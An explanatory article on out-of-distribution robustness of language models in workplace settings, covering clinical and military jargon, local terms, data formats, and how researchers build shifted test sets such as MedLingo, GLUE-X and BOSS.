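# Out-of-distribution robustness of language models in operational settings: jargon, scenarios and data formats

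## What counts as out of distribution for a language model

Out-of-distribution robustness is the degree to which a language model maintains its performance when its inputs differ from those it was trained or tested on. It matters most in *operational settings*, meaning the places, users, documents and systems involved when a model does real work. People on a hospital ward or in a sales office write for one another, so they abbreviate, leave out what their colleagues already know, and use ordinary words in senses an outsider would not guess.

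In *X-SYNTH*, Raghavan, Nychis and Murty (2026) describe a seller who receives an email with the subject "Create FZ for PO" and a contract attached. A colleague would know that FZ means Formal Zone, the sales platform's term for the record of a new business opportunity, that PO means purchase order, and that the seller should open a record for the deal in the contract. Given the email and the events around it, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the account and the correspondence, but it listed both abbreviations as unknown and reported that there was nothing to file. Raghavan, Nychis and Murty work for Workfabric AI and use the case to argue for their own system, but no outsider could work out what FZ means from its letters.

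A model can decline to answer or ask for help instead of guessing, which is called *abstention*. Abstention depends on *calibration*, or how closely the model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right.

### How a model learns from text

A language model learns by predicting text. During training, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation slightly more probable. Each occurrence of a pattern contributes to these adjustments, so over trillions of steps, a pattern that occurs a million times has a large effect and one that occurs in only three documents has almost none. The private vocabulary of one company may never appear in the training text.

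The abbreviation PO means "purchase order" in commerce and "by mouth" (*per os*) on a prescription. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 90 of every 100 uses in the training text mean "purchase order" and 10 mean "by mouth". When PO appears there without context, a model makes the fewest errors by always reading it as "purchase order", which is wrong 10 times in 100. On a ward where 98 of every 100 uses mean "by mouth", the same reading is wrong 98 times in 100, although the model has not changed.

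Most real inputs carry more clues than that. A current model should have little difficulty interpreting "500 mg PO", for example. The remaining errors tend to occur when there is little context or when a term has a purely local meaning. *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* (2026), a study of cybercrime communities, describes how models use their pretraining to expand abbreviations plausibly, but are confidently wrong when a community uses the letters differently. Models also have difficulty with expressions that are rare or that appeared after their training data ends.

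### Distribution, shift and the two things that can change

A *distribution* is the pattern of inputs from some source: which words, topics, situations and layouts occur, and how often. Yang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, give the usual formal condition. If P_train is the distribution behind the training data and P_test the distribution behind the test data, the test data are *out of distribution* (OOD) when

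P_train ≠ P_test.

*Distribution shift* is the difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Under a literal reading, almost all input is out of distribution (OOD), because no two sources match exactly. Even a hospital ward's Monday notes differ from its Friday notes. Calling input OOD is therefore not very informative without saying how it differs from the training data and by how much.

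Whether inputs are out of distribution depends on the data, not on how well the model scores. Yang and colleagues sometimes use the label for cases where a model's performance falls on new inputs, but that makes "models do worse out of distribution" true by definition. Some shifts don't lower performance. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained a model only on transcripts of telephone calls to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts and 82.3% on letters.

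Each test item pairs an input X with a right answer Y, and the joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X).

P(X) describes which inputs turn up. P(Y | X) describes which answer is right for a given input. Either can change.

Sometimes only the inputs change. For example, a model that sorts patient notes by urgency might be tested on notes with phrases like "patient complains of shortness of breath" and then used on a ward where nurses write "pt c/o SOB". The correct category is the same for both.

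*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example in which a local definition changes the right answer. A distribution agreement uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names in its Exhibit A, and another clause obliges the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Under the ordinary meaning of the word, the distributor would have to report a confusingly similar name that is not on the list, but under this contract it does not. GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly without the definition and correctly with it. A test run that tells the model what is unfamiliar, for example through a glossary, is a *disclosed condition*.

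A model that reads better can decode the nurses' shorthand, because the meaning can in principle be worked out from general medical English, but it still cannot work out the contents of Exhibit A from the reporting clause. The clause also looks ordinary, which makes the error harder to catch. On a vocabulary that Wu and Xiao made up for the purpose, GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of questions wrong when the term was a common word with a new local meaning, compared with 12.7% for invented words and 4.2% for words in their usual sense. The invented words were the rarest of all, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. The pattern is consistent with a model that falls back on a familiar meaning when one is available.

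Which of the two changes applies depends on what text the model receives. If it receives the full contract, the answer follows from the input, and only the input is unusual. But many systems retrieve only a few passages from a document, and these may omit the definition needed to determine the answer. In the contract experiments, only 29% to 44% of the retrieved sets contained the relevant definition.

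*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses *covariate shift* for a change in P(X), *label shift* for a change in P(Y | X) and *full shift* for a change in both. Many statisticians reserve "label shift" for a change in how often each answer occurs, so readers may need to check which sense a paper uses.

### Why web-scale training blurs the boundary

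For decades, it was obvious what counted as in distribution. Researchers split one dataset at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. To study distribution shift, they tested on a second dataset, and anyone could inspect both to see how they differed. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, trained classifiers on short film reviews by experts and tested them on long reviews by amateurs.

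Testers generally cannot inspect the training data of a current language model. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of pitfalls in security research, gives the example of GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI described only as "a variety of licensed, created, and publicly available data sources". Without seeing the training data, a tester cannot show that an input lies outside it, or rule out *contamination*, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a model can look robust merely because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

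Even when training data is public, it can be hard to tell whether a model was trained on a given test set. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, worked partly with OLMo2, a model family with open training data, but could not determine whether it had been trained on their test sets. Searching such a large corpus was harder than they expected, and statistical checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive.

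Yang and colleagues list two partial solutions to this problem, which are synthetic test items and real data from after the model's training cut-off. However, a new document may cover old topics in a familiar style, and a synthetic item may not resemble anything a user will send.

A third route is to train a model on data whose contents are known. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small model, with 25 million parameters, on simple machine-written stories free of typing errors, so typos are out of distribution for it in the strict sense. They also added typos to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and tested commercial models on it. With typos in 5% of the words, GPT-5-thinking-nano's score fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. These typos are out of distribution relative to the clean exam, but almost certainly not relative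 to the model's training data, since the web is full of typos.

### The working answer: name a reference

An input is out of distribution (OOD) only relative to some reference point, so anyone who calls inputs OOD should name that reference point and say how the inputs differ from it. Three reference points cover most practical cases. One involves *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset.

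| Reference | Who can inspect it | A claim it supports, for an invented maintenance depot |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Usually only the developer | The depot adopted this fault code after the model's training data ends |
| Fine-tuning data | Whoever did the fine-tuning | The fine-tuning set holds typed reports; these are dictated |
| Tests already passed | Anyone who holds the test items | The acceptance test used full sentences; the depot's log uses codes |

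For an organisation that buys access to a model, the tests the model has already passed are usually the only reference data it can read in full. A lower score on new inputs shows that the earlier score does not carry over to them, but not whether the training data contained anything similar. Whether the earlier score carries over is normally what the buyer needs to know, because it relied on that score.

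An input can also be out of distribution (OOD) relative to the job the model is meant to do. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) consider *agents*, language models that act through tools over many steps, and count a request as OOD when it falls outside the scope the provider set for the agent. They separate *far* OOD inputs, which differ in both subject and style, from *near* ones, which share the style but differ in meaning. Near cases are harder to detect, and they are common at work because a request for the wrong department looks much like a request for the right one.

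### Jargon, scenarios and data formats

Operational inputs can be unfamiliar in their words, in their circumstances or in their layout.

*Jargon* covers terms, abbreviations and ordinary words that one trade or organisation uses in a special sense. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "tears", which in a medical note can mean muscle ruptures.

A *scenario* is the set of facts, rules, tools and constraints around a task. It can be new to a model even when it is described in ordinary words. For example, a rail assistant may handle a failed signal and a closed track correctly when each occurs alone, but then face both at the same junction while the controller's usual telephone line is down.

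A *data format* is the form in which content reaches the model, including file type, table layout, field names and the syntax of logs or messages. The same stock list can arrive as a paragraph, a spreadsheet with headings, or a string of codes separated by slashes.

Real documents mix all of these. Consider an invented line from an aircraft maintenance log:

`312 | HYD PMP 2 | CANN TO 318 | AWP 14`

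Mechanics have taken the second hydraulic pump off aircraft 312 to repair aircraft 318, and 312 has been awaiting parts for 14 days. The maintenance record uses the jargon CANN (cannibalised, or stripped of a part to repair another aircraft) and AWP (awaiting parts). It has no column headings, so the 14 could be days, a quantity or a date. The model must also recognise that repairing one aircraft grounds the other. Asked which aircraft can fly tomorrow, a model might expand every abbreviation correctly and still list 312 as available. The wrong answer alone would not show whether the jargon, the format or the situation caused the error, so careful tests use *paired items*, two versions of one item that differ only in the feature under test.

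### Deliberate attacks and hard questions

Researchers disagree on whether to count adversarial inputs as out of distribution (OOD). Yang and colleagues include human-crafted adversarial data among the sources of OOD inputs. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) separates adversarial perturbation from natural shift, which it defines as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). In an adversarial perturbation, someone changes a particular input X by δ to make the model fail, while the correct answer Y stays the same, so (X, Y) becomes (X + δ, Y).

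It is useful to separate adversarial attacks from tests of distribution shift because their scores measure different things. An attack measures performance on the worst input an opponent can find, while a test of shift estimates performance on the inputs that a site's own people produce at work, without trying to fool the model. The same typo can belong to either, depending on whether an opponent chose it or a worker made it by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues left adversarial examples out of their benchmark because, they argued, such examples often have little to do with performance in real use.

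Difficulty is easy to confuse with distribution shift. A model may fail a long calculation in textbook wording even though that kind of problem is familiar. To measure the effect of shift, a tester compares a *reference set* of items in familiar form with a *shifted set* of items in the unfamiliar form or from the operational source. The *gap* is the score on the reference set minus the score on the shifted set, in percentage points. If the shifted items are also harder, the gap includes the effect of that added difficulty.

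Hendrycks and colleagues tested models on reading questions about news articles. A model trained on CNN articles scored 53.2% on CNN and 46.7% on the Daily Mail. The same type of model trained on the Daily Mail also did better on CNN, scoring 51.8% there and 48.2% on the Daily Mail. The first model's lower score on the Daily Mail therefore probably reflects harder questions rather than a loss from distribution shift.

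### What the 2020 study found

Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models on seven datasets, including both pretrained transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and the older designs they were replacing. The older models often lost far more performance when the test data differed from the training data. On a task of rating how alike two sentences are, a recurrent network (an LSTM, which reads word by word) fell from 75.7 to 38.3 when the sentences came from video captions instead of the picture captions it had trained on. RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, went from 94.2 to 94.3. Larger models were not necessarily more robust. Between expert and amateur film reviews, BERT Large lost 5.3 points and the smaller BERT Base lost 4.4, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining data than either, lost 2.8. The researchers attributed part of the improvement to larger and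 more diverse pretraining data. Quantity cannot explain all of it, because the GloVe word vectors in some of the weaker models came from roughly 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT.

These models were small by present standards, so the finding on size may not hold for current ones. Boglioni and colleagues later fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters, from two families, on sentence-inference tasks and tracked their scores on seven other test sets. One OPT model with 30 billion parameters scored 86.0% on one unfamiliar set but 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. After adjusting for performance on familiar data, they found that higher scores on one unfamiliar set went with higher scores on a second for some models and lower scores for others. The larger models showed no clearer pattern.

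## Why operational inputs differ from training data

Most pretraining text was published, usually for strangers to read, so it tends to define its terms and explain the background. People writing to colleagues rarely do either. This causes many of the differences between training data and operational inputs, and more build up as equipment, rules and habits change.

### Working text stays private

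Companies rarely publish their emails, tickets and databases. *Mind the Data Gap* (2024), a study of language models that combine data from company systems, calls this material "dark" data and judges that there is far more of it than public data. The models did worse on company data than on public benchmarks. The study considers two explanations, that the models had seen the benchmarks in training (contamination) or that company data differs from what they were trained on (distribution shift). It supports the second with an experiment in which the models scored about the same on a public benchmark and on similar test items that dated from after their training. If the models had been relying on memorised answers, their scores should have been lower on the new items.

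Because company data is private, researchers also have little to test on. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted dataset that realistically reflects a company's internal knowledge, so they generated about 500,000 documents in the style of nine sources, including Slack, Gmail and Jira. They added misfiled documents, near-duplicates and conflicting information to imitate a real archive. A synthetic archive can reproduce this disorder, but researchers cannot learn from it which words a particular company uses.

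In *Enterprise Large Language Model Evaluation Benchmark* (2025), all seven models scored below 0.3 for correctness on factual questions about one company, but above 0.8 for relevance when they summarised text. A summary needs only the text in the prompt, whereas the factual questions depended on knowledge that the company had never published. The models are now old, but newer ones have no better access to unpublished facts.

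### Shorthand, and how MedLingo measured it

Clinicians have limited time to write notes, so they abbreviate. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) compare a typical exam question, "A 27-year-old male presents to urgent care complaining of chest pain", with the hospital version, "27 yo M p/w CP". The same note has "Abd: Soft, NT, BS+", meaning that the abdomen is soft and not tender, with bowel sounds present. Maintenance staff write in much the same way. *Plant Memory* (2026) cites Brundage and colleagues, who argue that general-purpose language tools fail on maintenance text because of its vocabulary, brevity and implicit context.

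Jia and colleagues built a test called MedLingo to find out whether models learn clinical shorthand from public text. They searched 3,317 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, for strings shaped like abbreviations, such as two to five capital letters or short groups of letters joined by a slash. After filtering out common English words, they chose 100 terms of varying frequency and wrote a question about each, with help from OpenAI's o1 model. The questions contain little context, so a model cannot simply infer the meaning from the rest of the sentence.

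The researchers then estimated how many documents in three public collections of training text (Dolma, C4 and RedPajama) use each term in its clinical sense. A plain word search would count too many, because "CA" can mean cancer or California. They therefore counted the documents that contain both the abbreviation and its expansion, and had GPT-4o read a sample of up to 500 of them to judge whether the abbreviation really had the clinical meaning. The estimate is

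estimated documents = co-occurrence count × fraction of the sample judged relevant.

Clinicians use "fx" for "fracture". In an example with invented figures, 20,000 documents contain both terms, and GPT-4o labels 300 of a sample of 500 as relevant. The estimated number of relevant documents is therefore 20,000 × 300/500 = 12,000.

Counting co-occurrences misses documents in which "fx" means fracture but the full word never appears. Jia and colleagues therefore made a second estimate by sampling from all documents containing the abbreviation. If "fx" occurs in 1,000,000 documents and 8 of a sample of 500 use it clinically, the second estimate is 1,000,000 × 8/500 = 16,000. For MedLingo, they kept the larger of the two estimates. The second estimate can be rough, because each clinical use found in this example's sample adds 2,000 documents to it. Samples for short abbreviations that are common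 outside medicine often contained no clinical uses, so the researchers used only co-occurrence for a second test made up of such abbreviations.

The estimates bear little relation to what hospital staff write:

| Term | Meaning | Documents in Dolma (estimate) | Occurrences in MIMIC-IV discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 12 | 10,766 |
| ppx | prophylaxis | 594 | 20,231 |
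| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 875 | 179,351 |
| PRN | as needed | 91,284 | 1,043,282 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 204,479 | 1,824 |

One column counts documents and the other counts occurrences, so comparing the order of the terms is more informative than comparing the numbers directly. Glioblastoma, a brain tumour, comes first of the five in Dolma and last in the hospital notes. Across all 100 terms, the rank correlation between the two counts was 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

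How often a term appears in public text depends on who has reason to use it. Jia and colleagues sorted the Dolma documents by source type and found that 96% of those using "DLP" for dyslipidemia (abnormal blood fats) were research papers, while 61% of those using "Abx" for antibiotics came from patient forums. "Afebrile, vital signs stable" is a routine remark about a patient who is doing well, and few people outside a hospital would have reason to write it.

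### Which terms stronger models learn

Scores on MedLingo ranged from 0.38 for Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters) to 0.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Llama 3.3 (70 billion) at 0.83. The older LLaMA models allow a cleaner comparison of sizes because all four were trained on the same dataset. Their scores rose from 0.54 at 7 billion parameters to 0.71 at 65 billion, so larger models evidently need fewer examples of a term to learn it.

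In the second test, which uses acronyms from clinical notes, each model still did better on meanings that were more common in the training collections, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.72. Only larger models recognised some meanings. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models never recognised AMA as "advanced maternal age", but the largest did so 94% of the time.

Every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on AVSS. C4 and RedPajama contained no documents that used the term in this sense. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether Claude's training data included the term or the model inferred its meaning from similar phrases.

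Further training on medical text had mixed results. OpenBioLLM, a 70-billion-parameter model adapted to medicine, scored 0.80, slightly below the 0.83 of the general model Jia and colleagues compared it with. MeLLaMA, whose extra training included hospital notes, scored 0.84, while its base model scored 0.61. Some of those notes came from MIMIC-IV, which was also the source of the test's terms, so the result probably overstates how well MeLLaMA would do at another hospital.

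MedLingo covers only one hospital's intensive-care notes, but a model released in 2024 scored 0.96 on it, which suggests that stronger models can learn most jargon that has been published, even if only rarely. A test made up entirely of standard medical abbreviations may therefore reveal few problems in a current model. But a larger model trained on the same public text still has no examples of terms that an organisation has never published.

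### Local terms and local meanings

One example is the email "Create FZ for PO", which Claude Opus 4.6 could not interpret. Raghavan and colleagues' system inferred the meaning of FZ from 47 of the seller's earlier interactions with company software, and the meaning of PO from the seller's earlier messages with the sender. It then recommended filing the opportunity.

The example comes from a larger test on the work logs of five employees at a Fortune 500 company, each followed for 25 working days. The models had to find business opportunities that the employees later filed. Access to the right records made more difference than the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.6 found 20 of 210 opportunities on its own and 130 with the system's help. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, found none on its own and 120 with the system.

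Raghavan and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to company vocabulary, but their system also selects relevant records and combines evidence from several days. They did not measure vocabulary's contribution separately.

Familiar words can also have local meanings. Some of these meanings are shared across a trade and are easy to learn from public text. Sengupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Answer This?*, observed that "Java" always meant the software rather than coffee in a set of technical-support questions. Other meanings are specific to one company. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026) gives the example of "qualified opportunity", which each company defines for itself. In a hypothetical case, one sales team might require a confirmed budget and another only a returned phone call, so they would count different numbers of qualified opportunities from the same list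 of customers.

Industry standards only partly solve the problem. *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance* (2026) describes a system in which a language model creates failure codes from ISO 14224, an international standard for equipment reliability data. The codes may not cover every client's situations, so the designers also examine work orders that the system coded with low confidence.

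### Military language, public and classified

In October 2022, analysts at a US Army research centre used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to summarise and sort documents from a large Army experiment. They worked on classified networks, so they could not use a commercial service. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that T0 often did well but did worse on text full of Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. This was the analysts' impression, and the paper gives no error rate.

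The centre responded by fine-tuning open models on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. On 577 questions from Army courses, its third version scored 69.9%, compared with 60.8% for a general model of the same size and family. Llama 3, a newer general model with 8 billion parameters and no special Army training, scored 72.9%.

A more recent test, *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), gave similar results with questions written from public US military doctrine, government documents and defence news. GPT-5 answered 92.2% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but it had also helped to filter the questions, which may have raised its score. Park, In and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on defence material, which raised its score from 72.0% to 86.0%.

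These scores show that a strong general model has learned much of the published military language. They are weak evidence of how it would perform in the setting where T0 had trouble, because Park and colleagues used only public sources and acknowledge that their work covers classified procedures less well. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that a NATO exploratory team has also stressed the need for accurate knowledge of military language and jargon, especially in chatbots.

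### Meaning that depends on layout

A word's position in a document can determine its meaning. Jia and colleagues cite earlier work in which knowing the section of a clinical note was enough to choose an acronym's meaning with high accuracy. An export that drops the section headings removes this clue, even if it keeps the rest of the text.

Company databases pose a similar problem on a larger scale. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (2026) reports that databases average about 28 columns in Spider and about 54 in BIRD, two public tests of turning questions into database queries. Company databases have hundreds or thousands of columns, often with names an outsider could not guess.

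The same paper collects accuracy figures of about 91% on Spider, 77% on BIRD and almost zero on BEAVER, a test based on company data. These figures come from older models and do not isolate the effect of layout, because the databases differ in size, structure and naming. *BenchPress* (2025) adds that public test sets lack industry-specific vocabulary and abbreviations.

### Changes after training ends

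C4 dates from before the COVID-19 pandemic, so it contains no mention of the disease. When Jia and colleagues searched it for documents about masks and oxygen levels, most of the results were unrelated, including pages about spa treatments. A model trained only on C4 would have been trained on examples of the word "mask" but none of the later debate about masks.

Procedures change in the same way. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (2026) describes how Army doctrine writers have begun to use language models. In one case that Stenson reports, a model based a doctrine test question on an outdated manual, and the person preparing the test noticed only because they were an expert on the topic. Old manuals can reach a model through its training data or a document store that nobody has cleared out. In either case, the model may give a fluent, correctly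 worded answer based on a rule that no longer applies.

Many changes in operational inputs are hard to detect once a system is in use, so it helps to record them as they happen. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), which covers Air Force AI systems in general, warns that shifts often happen gradually and that even a sensor software update can cause one. For a language model, the equivalent might be a software update that renames a field in every log line.

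### Users adapt to the tool

People also change what they send to a model as they learn what it can and can't do well. Some start spelling out abbreviations that it has misread, which makes their inputs easier for the model to interpret. Others come to trust it and give it harder tasks.

The documented cases are less direct than those for the other causes. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that spent a year building language models into its planning and let each staff section have its own bots. The commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, concluded that the models were poor at developing courses of action because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space". If his staff act on that judgement, they will ask the bots fewer planning questions, and a test set drawn from the first month of use will no longer match the questions the bots receive.

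Using an AI tool can also change the documents it is later given. DefenseScoop reported in 2026 that the Army was training its doctrine writers to use approved AI tools in their work immediately. Future manuals may therefore contain passages that a model drafted and a person revised, and their style may be closer to text that models already handle well. Neither report measures a change in inputs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

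### How to list the shifts at one site

Which of these causes matter most depends on the site. The following procedure produces a ranked list before anyone writes a test item.

1. Sample real inputs in the form in which the model receives them, after any scanning, export or retrieval. Cover different teams and document types, and include night and weekend work. In a random sample of 300, a feature present in 1% of inputs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). Remove personal data before sharing the sample.

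2. Interview the people who write the inputs and those who act on the answers. Useful questions include which words new colleagues misunderstand, what people leave out because everyone knows it, and which requests they have stopped sending to the tool.

3. Count the terms. A pattern search like the one behind MedLingo will find most abbreviations, but it will miss ordinary words with local meanings, which have to come from the interviews and from any glossary. Then search public text for each term together with its local meaning. Terms with many matches are a lower priority. Terms that are common in public with a different meaning deserve particular attention, since Wu and Xiao found that these caused more errors than invented words.

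4. List every format in the sample, including file types, forms, exports and log syntax. Beside it, list the changes to procedures, equipment and software since the model's training cut-off and since its last test. If the system assigns codes, cases with low confidence may point to situations that the code list does not cover.

5. Rank the shifts by how often they occur and how much an error would cost.

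Here is the last step for an invented maintenance depot that sends 1,000 inputs a month to a model:

| Shift | Inputs per month | Hours lost per error | Hours lost if every answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torque table revised after the model's training | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| "Serviceable" used for parts still awaiting paperwork | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Stock list exported without column headings | 150 | 3 | 450 |
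| Abbreviations in fault reports | 600 | 0.5 | 300 |

The last column is an upper limit, because the model will get some of these inputs right, and only a test can show how many. The torque table ranks first with five inputs a month, while the abbreviations rank last despite being by far the most common shift. A random sample of 300 inputs would miss the torque table about 22% of the time, which is why the list of recent changes is a separate step. Hours of lost work are a poor measure where an error could injure someone, so any such shift should go into the test whatever its rank.

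## Designing the test set

Once a site has ranked its shifts, testers need to turn the list into questions with known answers. The test needs both a shifted set and a reference set. Testers can pair existing datasets from different sources, hold out part of their own data by site, user or date, transform familiar items, or collect new items from real work. Closely matched sets make it easier to tell what caused a difference in performance, but they often look less like the material that users send.

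### Pairing existing datasets

The easiest design pairs two public datasets that cover the same task but come from different sources. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies this design to GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks. It keeps GLUE's training data for eight tasks and adds 15 test datasets from elsewhere. For example, a model trained to label film reviews as positive or negative is tested on reviews from Yelp and Amazon. Both datasets in a pair need the same possible answers, so the researchers converted some labels, for instance by rounding decimal similarity ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 4.

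The best model, ELECTRA-large, averaged 89.2 on GLUE and 74.6 on the new sets. The researchers also had people label 1,000 items from each new set, after showing them instructions and a few familiar examples to give them roughly the same starting point as the models. The people averaged only 80.1, so some of the model's 14.6-point drop probably came from hard or ambiguous items rather than the change of source.

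Pairing two datasets holds the task and the possible answers constant, but topic, length, difficulty and labelling habits all change together. Nor does it guarantee that the second dataset is unfamiliar to the model. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two test datasets are out of distribution for the models it covers.

### The BOSS protocol

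Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (2023) that earlier researchers had picked dataset pairs by popularity, and that many pairs were too alike or too easy to reveal much. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one reference dataset and three shifted datasets. They explain the procedure with sentiment analysis, in which a model labels a text as positive, negative or neutral.

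1. Gather candidates. The researchers found seven suitable public datasets, after leaving out any released before the 2010s.

2. Choose the reference dataset. It should be large and varied, so that a model trained on it has a fair chance of learning the task. Two candidates had no neutral texts and two were too small. Of the rest, the researchers chose Amazon reviews, which cover 29 product categories.

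3. Measure how similar the datasets are. A model called SimCSE turns each text into a vector (a list of numbers), with similar vectors for texts of similar meaning. If a and b are the average vectors of two datasets, their similarity is

 100 × (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

 where 100 means that the averages point in the same direction. BOSS takes at most one dataset from each type of source and prefers those with low similarity.

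4. Demonstrate a fall in performance. The researchers trained T5-large, a language model from before the chatbot era, on the Amazon reviews and tested it on every candidate. Within each type of source, they gave priority to the dataset with the largest fall.

| Dataset | Texts | Similarity to Amazon | T5-large accuracy (%) | Role in BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Product reviews | 100 | 90.94 | Reference |
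| DSC | Product reviews | 86.02 | 95.63 | None |
| DynaSent | Sentences written to fool models | 57.30 | 47.38 | Shifted |
| Yelp | Customer reviews | 49.22 | 89.25 | None |
| IMDb | Film reviews | 36.67 | 92.69 | None |
| SST | Film reviews | 33.70 | 75.16 | Shifted |
| SemEval | Tweets | 24.74 | 49.90 | Shifted |

The similarity scores revealed at least one weak pair. Earlier researchers had often used IMDb and SST to represent a shift, but the two have a similarity score of 84.62. Similarity poorly predicted how much performance the model would lose, however, and in practice the choice of datasets depended largely on the measured drop. DynaSent is closer to Amazon than Yelp is, yet T5-large scored 42 points lower on it. The model did better on IMDb than on the Amazon reviews, perhaps because IMDb has no neutral texts to confuse with the other two classes.

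### Selecting datasets on which models fail

BOSS includes some datasets partly because a model did badly on them, so the selection partly explains a low average on BOSS. In the figures above, T5-large averaged 75.0% across all six candidate datasets, 15.9 points below its Amazon score. Across the three that BOSS includes, it averaged 57.5%, or 33.5 points below, so the selection more than doubled the gap.

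Choosing test items because models fail them causes further problems. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used an algorithm that removes the items simple classifiers get right when given one model's representation of the text. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The ranking of the models depended on which one was used for filtering, and human annotators had disagreed more often on the items that remained. Models built on the same base as the filtering model did especially badly. Phang, Chen and colleagues also found signs of this last effect in ANLI and AdversarialQA, two datasets in BOSS whose writers had tried to fool particular models.

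Filtering can also remove items that test skills the job requires. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) points out that items disappear if they test a skill the filtering model has already mastered. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) goes further and calls absolute scores on adversarially collected sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities".

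Some test items that models fail are broken. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. OpenAI audited a 27.6% subset that models often failed, and *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. A test set containing only these hard problems would have consisted mostly of flawed items.

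A low score also does not prove that a dataset exposes the weakness a tester cares about. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models by how much they relied on known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer because it appears near words from the question. They checked whether scores on various datasets gave the same ranking. The rank correlation was 0.70 for the familiar test data, but only 0.25 for SearchQA, one of the shifted datasets in BOSS.

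The objection therefore holds if someone uses a BOSS gap to predict how much performance a model will lose at work. It is weaker when the aim is to compare models or look for weaknesses, provided that the models under test had no part in the selection. BOSS also selects whole datasets, which keep their easy items. At a single site, testers can avoid most of the problem by ranking shifts by how often they occur and how serious the resulting errors would be, before any model has answered an item. If they still want to search for hard areas, they can use one batch of items for the search and report the score on a second. Using a second batch removes items that a model failed by chance, although the score still describes only the hard areas.

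### Holding out by site, user or date

If testers split their data at random, records from every source end up in both sets, which hides any shift between sources. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, describe an early handwriting-recognition contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. The training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples from high-school students. Systems with less than 1% error on held-out samples from the training source did substantially worse on the official test. To measure such a shift, testers keep a whole site, group of users or period out of the reference set and use it as the shifted set.

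A fixed model's score can vary with the date of the test items. Thomas and colleagues grouped the items in two benchmarks by year and found that GPT-5.6 scored higher on more recent questions about news but lower on more recent scientific citation predictions. In both cases, the most recent year's score predicted the next year's better than that of any other single year. They repeated the analysis with 19 open models and 12 datasets, and found that predicting a year's score from only the latest earlier year gave an average error about a third lower than using the average of all earlier years. A model's score on a test set that pools ten years of maintenance reports may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance next year.

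Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied shifts across users and locations in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of a million real chatbot requests. They fine-tuned pairs of small models, one on requests from the group being tested and the other on requests from a different group or an earlier period, and had GPT-4o judge which gave better answers. When the test requests came from later months, the model with older training data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. When the pair differed by user group, the model trained on other users' requests lost 87% and won 2%.

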